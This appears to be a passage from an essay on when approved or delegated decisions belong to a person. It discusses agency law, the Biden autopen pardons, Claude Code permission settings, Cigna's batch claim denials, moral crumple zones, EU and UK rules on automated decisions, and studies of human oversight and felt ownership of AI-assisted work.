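Sartre thought that even choosing an adviser commits a person. His example in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*, a lecture published in 1946, is the young man who came to him for advice, torn between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. A Christian might have gone to a priest. But some priests in occupied France collaborated, some resisted and some were waiting to see what happened, so in choosing a particular priest he would have chosen the kind of advice he got. The young man likewise knew Sartre would tell him that he was free and had to choose.

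Sartre's point holds as long as people know which way their adviser leans. Someone who consults a priest in the Resistance has more or less decided to fight. Few users could predict which side an AI model would take in a family dispute over a house, and the company can replace the model without renaming the product. If Mara lets an AI answer such questions, she may be accountable for relying on it, but its answers reveal much less about her than her choice of priest would.

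### Authority given in advance

The law of agency calls permission to act for someone else *actual authority*. According to the Restatement, an agent has it if, when he acts, he reasonably believes from what the principal has communicated to him that she wants him to act as he does. His authority therefore depends on more than the wording of her instruction. Suppose Mara tells a human agent to accept any offer above €180,000, and a new railway station then doubles prices in the street. If he knows about the station, he should realize that she would probably no longer agree to €200,000. He then loses his authority to accept it, even though she has said nothing. She can also revoke his authority at any time by telling him. But a buyer who reasonably believes he still has it may be able to hold her to the sale.

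A power of attorney is a document that grants such authority, often over most of a person's affairs. Traditionally it lapsed when the person lost mental capacity, which is when many people need it most, so American states now recognize *durable* powers that continue. An agent with a durable power can sell the house of a woman who no longer understands what a sale is. Legally the sale is hers, though she can't endorse it. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law that many states have adopted, requires the document to expressly grant certain powers, such as changing who benefits from her life insurance.

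Courts have long treated an authorized agent's signature as the principal's own. In 1701 an English court held that if a man authorizes someone else to sign his name on a bill of exchange, it is as if he had signed it himself. A Kentucky court wrote in 1830 that "in law, the signature is his". The Justice Department's *Whether the President May Sign a Bill* (2005) used these cases to answer President George W. Bush's counsel, who had asked whether the president could sign a bill by having a subordinate affix his signature, for example with an *autopen*, a machine that reproduces signatures. The department's lawyers concluded that he could, but stressed that they were not suggesting he could delegate the decision to approve the bill, only the physical act of signing once he had decided.

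### The autopen dispute

Twenty years later, Republicans and Democrats argued over whether President Joe Biden had kept to that distinction. Biden granted clemency to 4,245 people, more than any other president, and over 95 per cent of those grants came in his last three and a half months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). On 17 January 2025 alone he commuted 2,490 sentences. His staff used an autopen to sign many of the documents.

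Biden told *The New York Times* that he had made every decision. But *Trump doubles down on autopen claims as Biden blasts president* (Oppenheim, 2025) reported that for the large groups, he had approved categories and the standards for inclusion, not individual names. He individually discussed prominent people such as Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. After he had approved a category, aides made small changes to the lists when the Bureau of Prisons sent new information. They considered this routine and didn't check with him.

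In the statement *Oversight Committee Releases Report on the Biden Autopen Presidency* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority alleges that Biden's aides exercised presidential authority without his direct authorization and kept poor records of what he had approved. It calls the resulting actions "null and void". According to The Daily Signal's *Biden Autopen Actions ‘Non-Delegable’ and ‘Invalid,’ Legal Analysis Finds*, a group called the Oversight Project argues that a president can't delegate clemency power at all. A document on Sen. Ted Cruz's website contrasts Biden with earlier presidents who debated their criteria in public and issued proclamations they had unquestionably directed.

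House Oversight Democrats (2025) replied that 14 former officials and aides had contradicted the Republicans' claims in nearly 60 hours of testimony. Brown and Cappelletti (2025), in *Republicans unveil report advancing contested claims suggesting White House officials enacted policies*, noted that the committee gave no specific example of a policy enacted without Biden's knowledge. Jacobson (2025), in *No, Donald Trump can’t unilaterally revoke Biden ‘autopen’ pardons*, quoted legal scholars who pointed out that the Constitution doesn't require a president to sign pardons, and that presidents haven't personally signed one for each person covered by a mass amnesty. One of them, Frank Bowman, called Biden's statement that he intended the pardons "the end of the story".

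If Biden decided on a grant, the autopen was only his means of signing it, as Mara's implant is her means of sending a letter. It is harder to say whether approving a category of grants made each one his own decision.

Biden said the people whose sentences he commuted on 17 January had been convicted of nonviolent drug offences. The next day Bradley Weinsheimer, a senior ethics lawyer at the Justice Department, wrote that calling them nonviolent was "untrue, or at least misleading". He listed recipients with violent records, including a man who had killed a woman and her two-year-old daughter after the woman threatened to report his drug dealing. The department had marked this man's case as problematic. Weinsheimer wrote that he had no idea whether the president knew about these backgrounds.

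If Biden's standard concerned only the offence a person was serving time for, and he understood that some of these people had been violent in the past, then he effectively decided about this man when he approved the category. If he took "nonviolent" to mean that a person had no violent past, the grant went to someone he had meant to leave out. The policy would still express his values, but this grant wouldn't, even if it was legally valid.

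Weinsheimer also found that one warrant, which covered "offenses described to the Department of Justice", did not make clear what the president had decided. In an email to the White House and to colleagues at the Justice Department (2025), he wrote that officials would need a statement or direction from the president on how to interpret this wording, and set out four possible meanings. He suggested listing the covered offences for each inmate, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden ignored DOJ warnings over legally flawed autopen pardons*. With such a list, the president would again have been deciding individual cases rather than a whole class of them.

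A president can avoid this problem by defining in the pardon itself who is covered. In 1977, when Jimmy Carter pardoned people who had evaded the Vietnam draft, his proclamation specified the offences, the dates and the exceptions, and anyone who fitted the definition was pardoned. Biden's staff had to turn his categories into lists of names, which gave them more room to depart from what he meant. An AI that interprets a loosely worded rule has similar room.

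In December 2025 President Donald Trump declared every document signed with Biden's autopen void. Scholars told Jacobson that the declaration had no effect by itself, and that the government would have to prove in court that Biden had not authorized a pardon in order to undo it. In The Daily Signal's *Oversight Project Demands DOJ to Act on Trump Reversal*, critics complained that the Justice Department was still releasing people under the commutations. CBS News' *Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed* cited a source who said in March 2026 that federal prosecutors in Washington had closed their inquiry. But *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* (Wehner and Spunt, 2026) cited a senior official who said that an investigation was continuing. No court appears to have ruled on whether approving a category is enough.

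### How people give permission to AI agents

Software developers now make similar choices every day. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. A user can approve each command, approve a plan before the work starts, write a rule that allows a class of commands, or bypass the permission checks altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how people use these settings:

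| What the user gives permission for | What users do |
|---|---|
| One command | They approve 97% of requests. |
| A plan | They reject 39% of plans. |
| A class of shell commands | 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing one by June 2026. |
| Everything | 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. |

Users seem to give plans much more thought than individual commands. This may be partly because most commands are routine, while a plan contains more to disagree with. But a user who rejects a plan can change the direction of the work and all the commands that follow from it, while if they object only to a command, the AI may carry out the same plan in another way.

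The rules are often broader than they look. Many users allow any command that runs Python, a common programming language. Because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing any command. Someone who writes one to stop a stream of harmless requests may not realize how much it permits.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people give broader permission as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of *turns* compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's instruction and its next stop. Experienced users apparently stop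 checking each step and instead watch for something that needs correcting.

Many of these interruptions do more than block an action. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of cases), and in 5 per cent they changed what they wanted partway through. The agent also stops by itself, most often to offer a choice between approaches. It stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. So a user who has approved everything in advance may still shape the work as it proceeds.

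The study has some weaknesses as evidence about ownership. Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. People who disliked giving an agent so much freedom may have quit before reaching 750 sessions, which would make experience seem to increase trust more than it does. Almost all of this work is programming, where a user can often undo a mistake.

Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started by default in a mode where an automated check reviews the agent's actions instead of the user. Users who deliberately keep this setting have given a general permission, but those who never noticed the change have only left the default in place.

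### Five hundred clicks or one rule

Suppose an AI sends Mara 500 proposals in a month and she spends three seconds approving each one. That takes 25 minutes. She could instead spend 25 minutes thinking about one rule and let the AI apply it 500 times.

If the AI is sorting photographs, she should decide on each one with a click. Three seconds is long enough to tell whether she likes a picture, and she probably couldn't put her taste into a rule. If the AI is answering requests for visits and calls, a rule is likely to reflect her values better than clicking would. Each visit may look fine on its own, so she could approve them all and find that she has no quiet days left. With 25 minutes to think, she can work out how much company she enjoys and whom she would always make time for, which no single request would prompt her to do.

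Suppose she would turn down 40 of the 500 requests if she thought about them properly. Thirty are of kinds she can foresee, such as late-evening visits. The other ten are oddities, such as a lunch that falls on the anniversary of her mother's death. The table shows how many of these 40 the AI would still accept if she thinks of every foreseeable kind and the AI applies her rule correctly.

| How Mara spends 25 minutes | Foreseeable mistakes | Oddities | Total |
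|---|---|---|---|
| 500 clicks, if a glance reveals one mistake in five | 24 | 8 | 32 |
| 500 clicks, if a glance reveals nine in ten | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| One rule | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 minutes on a rule, then 30 seconds on each of 20 unusual requests | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Clicking does better than the rule alone only if a glance reveals more than three quarters of the mistakes. The last row is for a case in which the AI flags six of the ten oddities for Mara to examine and she catches all six. Examining what the AI flags may be the best use of her time if it is good at noticing what is unusual. However, the table makes rules look better than they are, because a badly written rule repeats its mistake. If Mara bans evening visits and forgets that her physiotherapist comes at eight, she loses every session until she notices.

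The rule makes the results more her own because it contains her reasons. If she had cared more about company than quiet, she would have written a different rule and had a different month. If she had clicked quickly through the requests, her month would have depended mostly on what the AI proposed. Making fewer mistakes doesn't make the results her own, since an assistant who knew her well could make as few without consulting her.

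### When a rule goes out of date

A later action is Mara's own only if she could have foreseen roughly what her rule would cover. She must also know the rule's main exceptions, and the AI must be able to recognize them. She must be able to revoke the rule in time and see enough of its results to know when to do so.

Her rule in Version D could come to cover more than she intended without any change in its wording, even though its number makes its scope look easy to foresee. Suppose she was thinking of formal offers when she set it, and an update then makes the AI treat informal questions as offers too. When her brother writes, "Would you take 200 for your half?", the AI sells. The railway station could also make the rule outdated without any change to the AI. A human agent who knew about the station would have lost his authority, but software that only compares two numbers would accept the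 offer.

Mara may have told the AI to ask her about any offer from her family. The AI could still miss an offer from a company her brother set up to buy the house, or a newer model might not apply an exception that the old one did. Some reasons for an exception also arise only after a person writes the rule. If her brother later decides to knock the house down, Mara may not want to sell to him at any price, but she had no reason to mention demolition when she wrote the rule months earlier.

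She can revoke the rule about the house as long as she remembers it, has her implant connected and acts before the AI accepts the offer. After that, revoking it only prevents further sales, and she has no other share of the house to sell. Reviewing the results doesn't help her either, because the only result is the sale itself. The rule about visits produces results every week, so she can correct it after a bad one, though she would need to start checking again if the company replaced the model.

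But suppose Mara had her brother in mind when she set the rule, prices haven't moved, and she still thinks anything above €180,000 is enough. Then the sale is her own decision, made in advance, much like the tenant's rent. If she now wants to keep the house but hasn't told the software, the sale expresses what she valued months ago. Her brother may still be entitled to rely on it.

She could protect herself by having the AI tell her when an offer meets the rule and then wait a day before acting. Version D would then be much like Version E, except that if she said nothing, she would at least have thought about the price beforehand.

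## When is human approval only a rubber stamp?

Mara chose to let a rule answer offers for her half of the house. Some organizations want the speed of a rule where the law requires a person to judge each case. They can apply the rule first and then have somebody sign the results. If that person would have signed any results, the approval is a *rubber stamp*.

### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In the autumn of 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had a blood test because his bones hurt. It confirmed that he was short of vitamin D. His insurer, Cigna, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A doctor employed by Cigna signed the refusal letter. In many American states, a company doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

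In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organization, described how Cigna produced denial letters, using internal records it reviewed with The Capitol Forum. Cigna kept a list of the tests and treatments it accepted for each diagnosis. An algorithm, much simpler than a language model, flagged claims that didn't match the list. Doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

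Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. It also said the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. When ProPublica asked whether the system let doctors reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect" but declined to give details. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

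Cigna officials decided which claims to deny. In 2014 they considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. They estimated that Cigna would then turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. They expected unhappy customers but added the test anyway. This was a considered decision about a whole class of claims, and it belonged to the officials. The doctors who later signed the denials contributed only their signatures, which made the denials look like individual medical judgements.

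A doctor who had studied the list and agreed with it might be right to call the policy behind the denials her own, but not the denials themselves. Van Terheyden was entitled to a judgement about his own claim, and she could not have made one without looking at it.

The patient appealed, but another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was what revealed it. An outside reviewer concluded that the test had been necessary, and Cigna paid. If the second Cigna doctor read the file and believed the reason given for the denial, the refusal was that doctor's own decision, even though it was a bad one. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of people to appeal.

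### Blame without control

Van Terheyden suspected that the doctor who signed his denial letter had been careless, understandably, since hers was the only name on it. But he couldn't see most of the people who had shaped the denial. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes a similar pattern in accidents, where a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

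One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A blockage stopped the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

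Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that without "human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. The operators had made serious mistakes. But other people had designed a control room that misled them, and managers had kept the reactor running even though they had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that became blocked.

Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, so the autopilot switched off and handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response when a plane is losing lift. The controls didn't let either pilot feel what the other was doing. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. When a pilot began to correct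 the angle, the warning came back on, as if he had made things worse. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

American news reports focused on the pilots' failure to understand the situation. Some mentioned further down that Airbus knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. Elish also points out that younger pilots had spent most of their careers watching the automation fly, so they had little practice taking over when it stopped.

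In both cases, control had moved to the automated system and the people who designed and managed it, but people still blamed whoever was nearest when it failed. So blaming someone for a decision doesn't show that the decision was their own. The participants who blamed the nurse in the triage experiments may also have been responding to how close she was to the machine.

Elish chose these accidents to illustrate an idea, so we can't infer from them how common moral crumple zones are. She also describes an exception. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The facts had emerged only after months of investigation, and the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. She is writing about public blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability.

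The operators and pilots also differ from someone who approves an AI's proposal, because they took actions of their own. Switching off the pumps was the operators' decision, though they based it on false information. Elish mentions a closer parallel, Tesla's 2015 proposal that a self-driving car should change lanes only after the driver signed off by clicking the turn signal. A driver who checks the mirror first is judging whether the manoeuvre is safe, but one who has learned to click at every prompt takes on the blame for a collision without having made that judgement.

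That driver might deserve the blame, since they could have checked the mirror. The same may be true of a doctor who signs denials without reading them, although Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. A person can be accountable for rubber-stamping a proposal because they should have made a decision and didn't.

### The one who decides must hear

Courts faced this problem long before computers. In the early 1930s, the US Secretary of Agriculture capped the fees that firms charged to sell livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that he had signed the order without hearing or reading any of the evidence or arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear," and the Supreme Court held that if the firms' complaint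 was true, they had not received the full hearing the law required.

Hughes required the secretary to consider and weigh the evidence himself, but not to sit through every session. Assistants could take, sift and analyse the evidence, and the secretary could "hear" it by reading. By this standard, an official could use an AI's summary of a case, as long as they also weighed the evidence it summarized and didn't just adopt the AI's conclusion.

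The rule is hard to enforce. When the same dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said the secretary should not have had to testify about how he reached his decision, just as a judge wouldn't have to. Courts therefore usually presume that an official who signed an order also considered it. This spares honest officials from repeated questioning, but it also protects some who signed without considering the order.

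*Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985) concerned a judge who used somebody else's draft. Phyllis Anderson was the only woman who applied to be recreation director of a small city in North Carolina, and she sued for sex discrimination after the city hired a man. After the trial, the judge announced in a short memorandum that she had won and explained why. He then asked her lawyer to write detailed findings, let the city object to them, and issued a final version that differed from the draft.

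The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy the winning side's proposed findings word for word, but said that copied findings are still the trial court's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. In the case before it, the Court saw no reason to doubt that the findings represented the judge's own conclusions.

The two rulings are consistent if the test is whether the judge considered the case, not who wrote the text. The judge in Anderson had heard the witnesses and reached a conclusion before he asked for a draft. But if a judge receives an AI's finished ruling before forming a view, the draft can supply the conclusion as well as the wording. An appeals court might still treat that ruling as the judge's own, but this would settle only its legal status. Similarly, ratification can bind Mara to a sale without showing that the sale expresses her values.

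### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents. An organization might hope to avoid the article by having an employee click to approve each result.

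The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified only as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her, it told her the score and roughly how it calculated such scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

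The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application. The CJEU also wanted to close a loophole. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain how it had reached the score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it didn't know.

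The court found an automated decision earlier in the process, so it did not need to decide whether a human at the bank had also made one. It did not investigate how carefully bank employees worked. The ruling makes it harder for a company to avoid the rules by placing a person between its algorithm and the people it affects.

Britain now has a more direct test in section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force in February 2026. A decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. The government can specify in regulations which kinds of involvement count. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and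 the law firm Shoosmiths, says that human review must be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

A significant decision may still be lawful without meaningful human involvement, but the organization must tell people about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The organization faces tighter restrictions if it uses sensitive data, such as health records.

The same section sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them, so it is enough that someone could have intervened. Cigna's denials would count as partly human under this test because each batch waited for a doctor's click, whereas the ordinary test would also require the click to be meaningful.

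Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while using them. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A recruitment tool like Susan's would normally count as high-risk. These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which cites delays in preparing the necessary technical standards. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

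According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), the requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the act's Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

### What the person can change

Words like "meaningful" and "effective" leave developers to guess what to build. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make these words more precise with the *oracle machine*, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source (here, the human) a question, and continue with the answer.

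A question is a *real query* if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. Merely being able to stop the program doesn't count. Chiodo and colleagues then distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries, and illustrate them with a route planner:

| Arrangement | Real queries | A route planner | Mara's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | It shows one route, which the driver can take or ignore. | Versions A and E |
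| Endpoint action | One, at the end | It shows several routes, and the driver picks one. | Version B |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | It asks when the driver must arrive and who is coming, and might suggest the train instead. | Mara and the AI work out a reply over several rounds. |

In trivial monitoring, the program's output depends only on its input, so every human who doesn't stop it gets the same result. Chiodo and colleagues argue that this can't be "meaningful" or "effective" oversight, and that regulators should encourage involved interaction, in which each question the person asks gives them some insight into what the program is doing. But after a long exchange, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused a mistake. They suggest borrowing from British asbestos cases, in which courts held several employers liable for increasing a worker's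 risk of cancer, although nobody could prove which of them had caused it.

The classification is useful because a developer can apply it before anyone uses the system. But it is based on the number of questions, not on how much each answer can change the result. Picking from three drafts and completely rewriting a draft at the end are both endpoint actions. A single choice from a list of 1,048,576 options could in theory replace twenty yes-or-no questions fixed in advance, but only the twenty questions would be useful to a person.

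It also treats stopping the program as producing no output, though stopping it can have an important result for somebody. Van Terheyden might have got his $350 if a Cigna doctor had opened his file and refused to sign the denial. So a doctor can have only a "trivial" effect on the computation and still make a difference to the patient.

Finally, a person who can affect the result may not use that ability. Chiodo and colleagues interpret the SCHUFA ruling as finding that the banks had slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring by passing the score on as their own verdict. The judgment doesn't go that far, but such a slip is plausible. If a bank employee refuses everyone below a fixed score and accepts everyone else, a line of code could replace the employee and the same people would get loans.

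In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) adopt an account of moral responsibility under which someone overseeing a delivery drone is responsible for a crash only if they understood why it was happening and how to prevent it, and caused or contributed to it. They argue that if oversight is meant to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, designers have to ensure that overseers have both this knowledge and the power to affect the outcome.

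In an experiment on the effect of limiting people's choices, 274 participants watched a simulated drone get into ten critical situations. In each, they had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants an AI had disabled all but four, two or one of them. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had known less and had less causal influence. Having two, four or six options made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Participants rarely rejected every action. Even those with only one rejected it in only about 3 per cent of cases, probably because doing so couldn't save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this kind of alternative a pseudo-choice, and it gives an approver little control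 over the outcome.

The people with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available in the first nine situations. Human judgement added nothing to safety in those situations, and Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require oversight in such cases. Their participants had no real drone to lose, and how responsible they felt isn't the same as how responsible they were.

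Still, the two conditions help explain what is missing in other cases. Cigna's doctors had causal power, because the denials needed their signatures, but they lacked the knowledge in the files. A driver who sees what is about to happen but is warned only 0.2 seconds before a collision has knowledge but no causal power. Chiodo and colleagues report that this was all the warning Uber's self-driving car gave its safety driver before it killed a pedestrian in 2018, though the driver was reportedly looking at her phone.

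The power to change the outcome matters more for accountability than for attributability, or whether the decision is one's own. Mara's considered yes was still her own, even though her faulty implant would have gone ahead if she had said no. But she could not have given a considered yes without knowing what she was agreeing to.

### Why rejection rates prove little

An organization might point to how often its reviewers reject proposals to show that they are doing their job. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are bad. A careful reviewer who catches 18 of the bad ones and wrongly rejects about 10 good ones will have rejected about 28 in all, or 2.8 per cent.

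Another reviewer reads nothing. He rejects 2.8 per cent of the proposals at random, perhaps because his manager would become suspicious if he approved everything. On average he catches about 0.6 of the 20 bad ones. The last column shows what would happen if the organization also slipped in ten errors of its own, which are as hard to spot as the real ones:

| Reviewer | Rejection rate | Bad proposals caught, of 20 | Good proposals rejected | Planted errors caught, of 10 |
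|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 2.8% | 18 | 10 | 9 |
| Rejects at random | 2.8% | 0.6 | 27.4 | 0.3 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two reviewers have the same rejection rate, though one catches about thirty times as many bad proposals as the other. A higher rate wouldn't be strong evidence of careful review either, because someone who rejected 10 per cent at random would catch only 2 bad proposals and reject 98 good ones.

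A low rate doesn't show that a reviewer is careless. If every proposal is good, the perfect reviewer approves them all, just like the third reviewer in the table. They differ in what they would have done with a bad one. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests, but we can't tell from that whether they read them. Similarly, a bank that nearly always agrees with a credit score may be deferring to it, or may have examined the applicants and reached the same conclusions.

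Examining the reviewers' rejections would help. About 64 per cent of the careful reviewer's rejections were justified, compared with 2 per cent of the random reviewer's. An auditor could also check 100 of each reviewer's approvals. The careful reviewer's sample would contain at least one bad proposal about one time in five, compared with nearly nine times in ten for the random reviewer's. But somebody has to judge each of these proposals again, and that person might be rubber-stamping too.

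### Planted errors and review times

An organization that plants errors knows the right answer in advance. Airports already use this method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Ten planted errors are enough to tell the two reviewers apart. The careful reviewer will catch at least seven about 99 per cent of the time, while the random reviewer will miss all ten about three times in four.

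The planted errors must resemble the mistakes the AI really makes. If they are too crude, a reviewer can catch them at a glance and still miss everything subtle. The organization also has to remove any that reviewers miss before they take effect, which is easy with an insurance claim but hard with a message that goes out immediately. Reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully, which would be a good reason to tell them about it.

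Many decisions, such as whether Susan should hire a given applicant, have no clear right answer, so an organization can't test reviewers by planting an error. It could instead take old cases and reverse some of the AI's recommendations. Half of the reviewers would see a draft that rejects an applicant, and the other half would see an equally polished draft that accepts the same person. If 95 per cent of each group approved the draft they saw, and the groups were otherwise alike, then at least 90 per cent of reviewers would have approved either draft. For those reviewers, the AI's recommendation determined the decision. This test comes closest to measuring rubber-stamping itself, because it checks whether people would approve a proposal whatever it recommended.

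Even if a reviewer passes all these tests, the decisions might not be entirely her own. Susan could catch every unqualified applicant the company planted and still not know how the tool weighed the others, so the attributability gap would remain.

Review times are easier to collect, since software usually records them. They are most useful for identifying approvals that can't have involved any thought. Reading a 300-word letter at 250 words a minute takes 72 seconds, so someone who approves it after five seconds hasn't read it all. Nobody can open and assess a medical file in 1.2 seconds. But a short review is less suspicious if the proposal is simple, such as keeping or deleting a photograph.

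A long review time is weak evidence that a reviewer considered the proposal, because the reviewer may have opened it and then done something else. If an organization sets a minimum time, some reviewers will wait it out and then click. Comparing times across cases is more informative. A person who is judging each proposal should usually take longer over complicated ones, so a reviewer who spends the same 40 seconds on a routine renewal as on a disputed claim probably isn't judging each one.

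The measurements are most useful together. A fast reviewer who catches the planted errors may just be experienced, while a slow one who misses them may be trying hard but lack the necessary information or training. If a reviewer is fast and misses nearly all of them, the approval probably adds little.

All of this describes a reviewer's habits, not any particular decision. A reviewer who catches nine out of ten planted errors in the morning may approve the last forty proposals of the afternoon without reading them. A patient whose claim was among those forty would learn little from the reviewer's average about how that claim was handled.

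## Do people feel, and do others judge, that an approved decision is theirs?

Researchers have measured how carefully people review proposals by planting errors and timing the reviews. They have also asked people whether the work they approved feels like theirs, and asked onlookers whose decision it was.

### Work that people disown

In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in August 2026, asking them to describe two tasks they had recently done with AI, one that felt like their own and one that didn't. Of the 117 people who began the survey, 64 described at least one task and 52 finished. The researchers recruited through professional networks, social media and university mailing lists, so their sample leaned towards highly educated people who used AI heavily and could afford to pay for it.

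People felt that work was theirs when they had led it, revised it over several rounds or rewritten it, but not when they had merely approved what the AI produced. "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge," one person wrote. Some felt more ownership after a bad draft, because disagreeing with it helped them work out what they wanted to say.

People also disowned work they didn't understand. One respondent who understood little of a project's code wouldn't call it their own work and didn't feel responsible for it.

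Another result fits poorly with the view that people own only what they originate. When asked whether they could have done the task without AI, 42 per cent of respondents answered "definitely yes" for the task they felt was theirs, compared with 63 per cent for the task they felt was not. Two respondents had long wanted to make children's books or graphic novels but couldn't draw. AI produced the illustrations they had imagined, and they felt strongly that the results were theirs.

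The two would-be illustrators still supplied the vision, so a defender of origination could say that they originated the part that mattered. The gap of 21 percentage points is also only about a dozen people. The disowned tasks were often routine emails and formatting, which people can easily do but would rather not. Someone may disown an email they never cared about, whoever wrote it. Since respondents chose their own examples, the survey can't separate the effect of merely approving something from the effect of not caring about it.

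### Does asking for changes help?

An experiment can separate them better, because the researchers decide who gets to revise. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to name a goal, such as walking more or spending less time on their phones. An AI then built most of them an app to help. Some participants could ask for up to three revisions. Everyone answered three questions about what motivates them, but the AI received only some participants' answers.

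Being able to ask for revisions had no detectable effect on participants' sense of ownership. In an exploratory comparison, personalization alone raised it by 0.42 standard deviations. Participants who had both personalization and the option to ask for revisions showed no clear gain. Those who asked for the most revisions felt the least ownership, perhaps because people who disliked their app kept asking for changes.

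These revisions gave people little control. The software rebuilt the whole app each time from only the original plan and the latest request, so a second revision could undo the first. Many of the people in the survey by Wei and colleagues had rewritten the work themselves, which is more like typing "50" into the bank's form than asking the bank's AI to reconsider.

The effect of personalization is a bigger problem for treating felt ownership as a sign of real ownership. Participants whose answers reached the AI had done no more than those whose answers didn't, yet they felt more ownership, apparently because the app suited them better rather than because they had decided more of it.

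Wang and Pushkarna (2026), in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, tried giving people control before the AI generates anything. Their tool turns a request for a picture, story or video into a diagram of what the AI has assumed, such as a patio the user never mentioned. Users can then correct the assumptions and answer questions, which should keep a polished first draft from anchoring their thinking.

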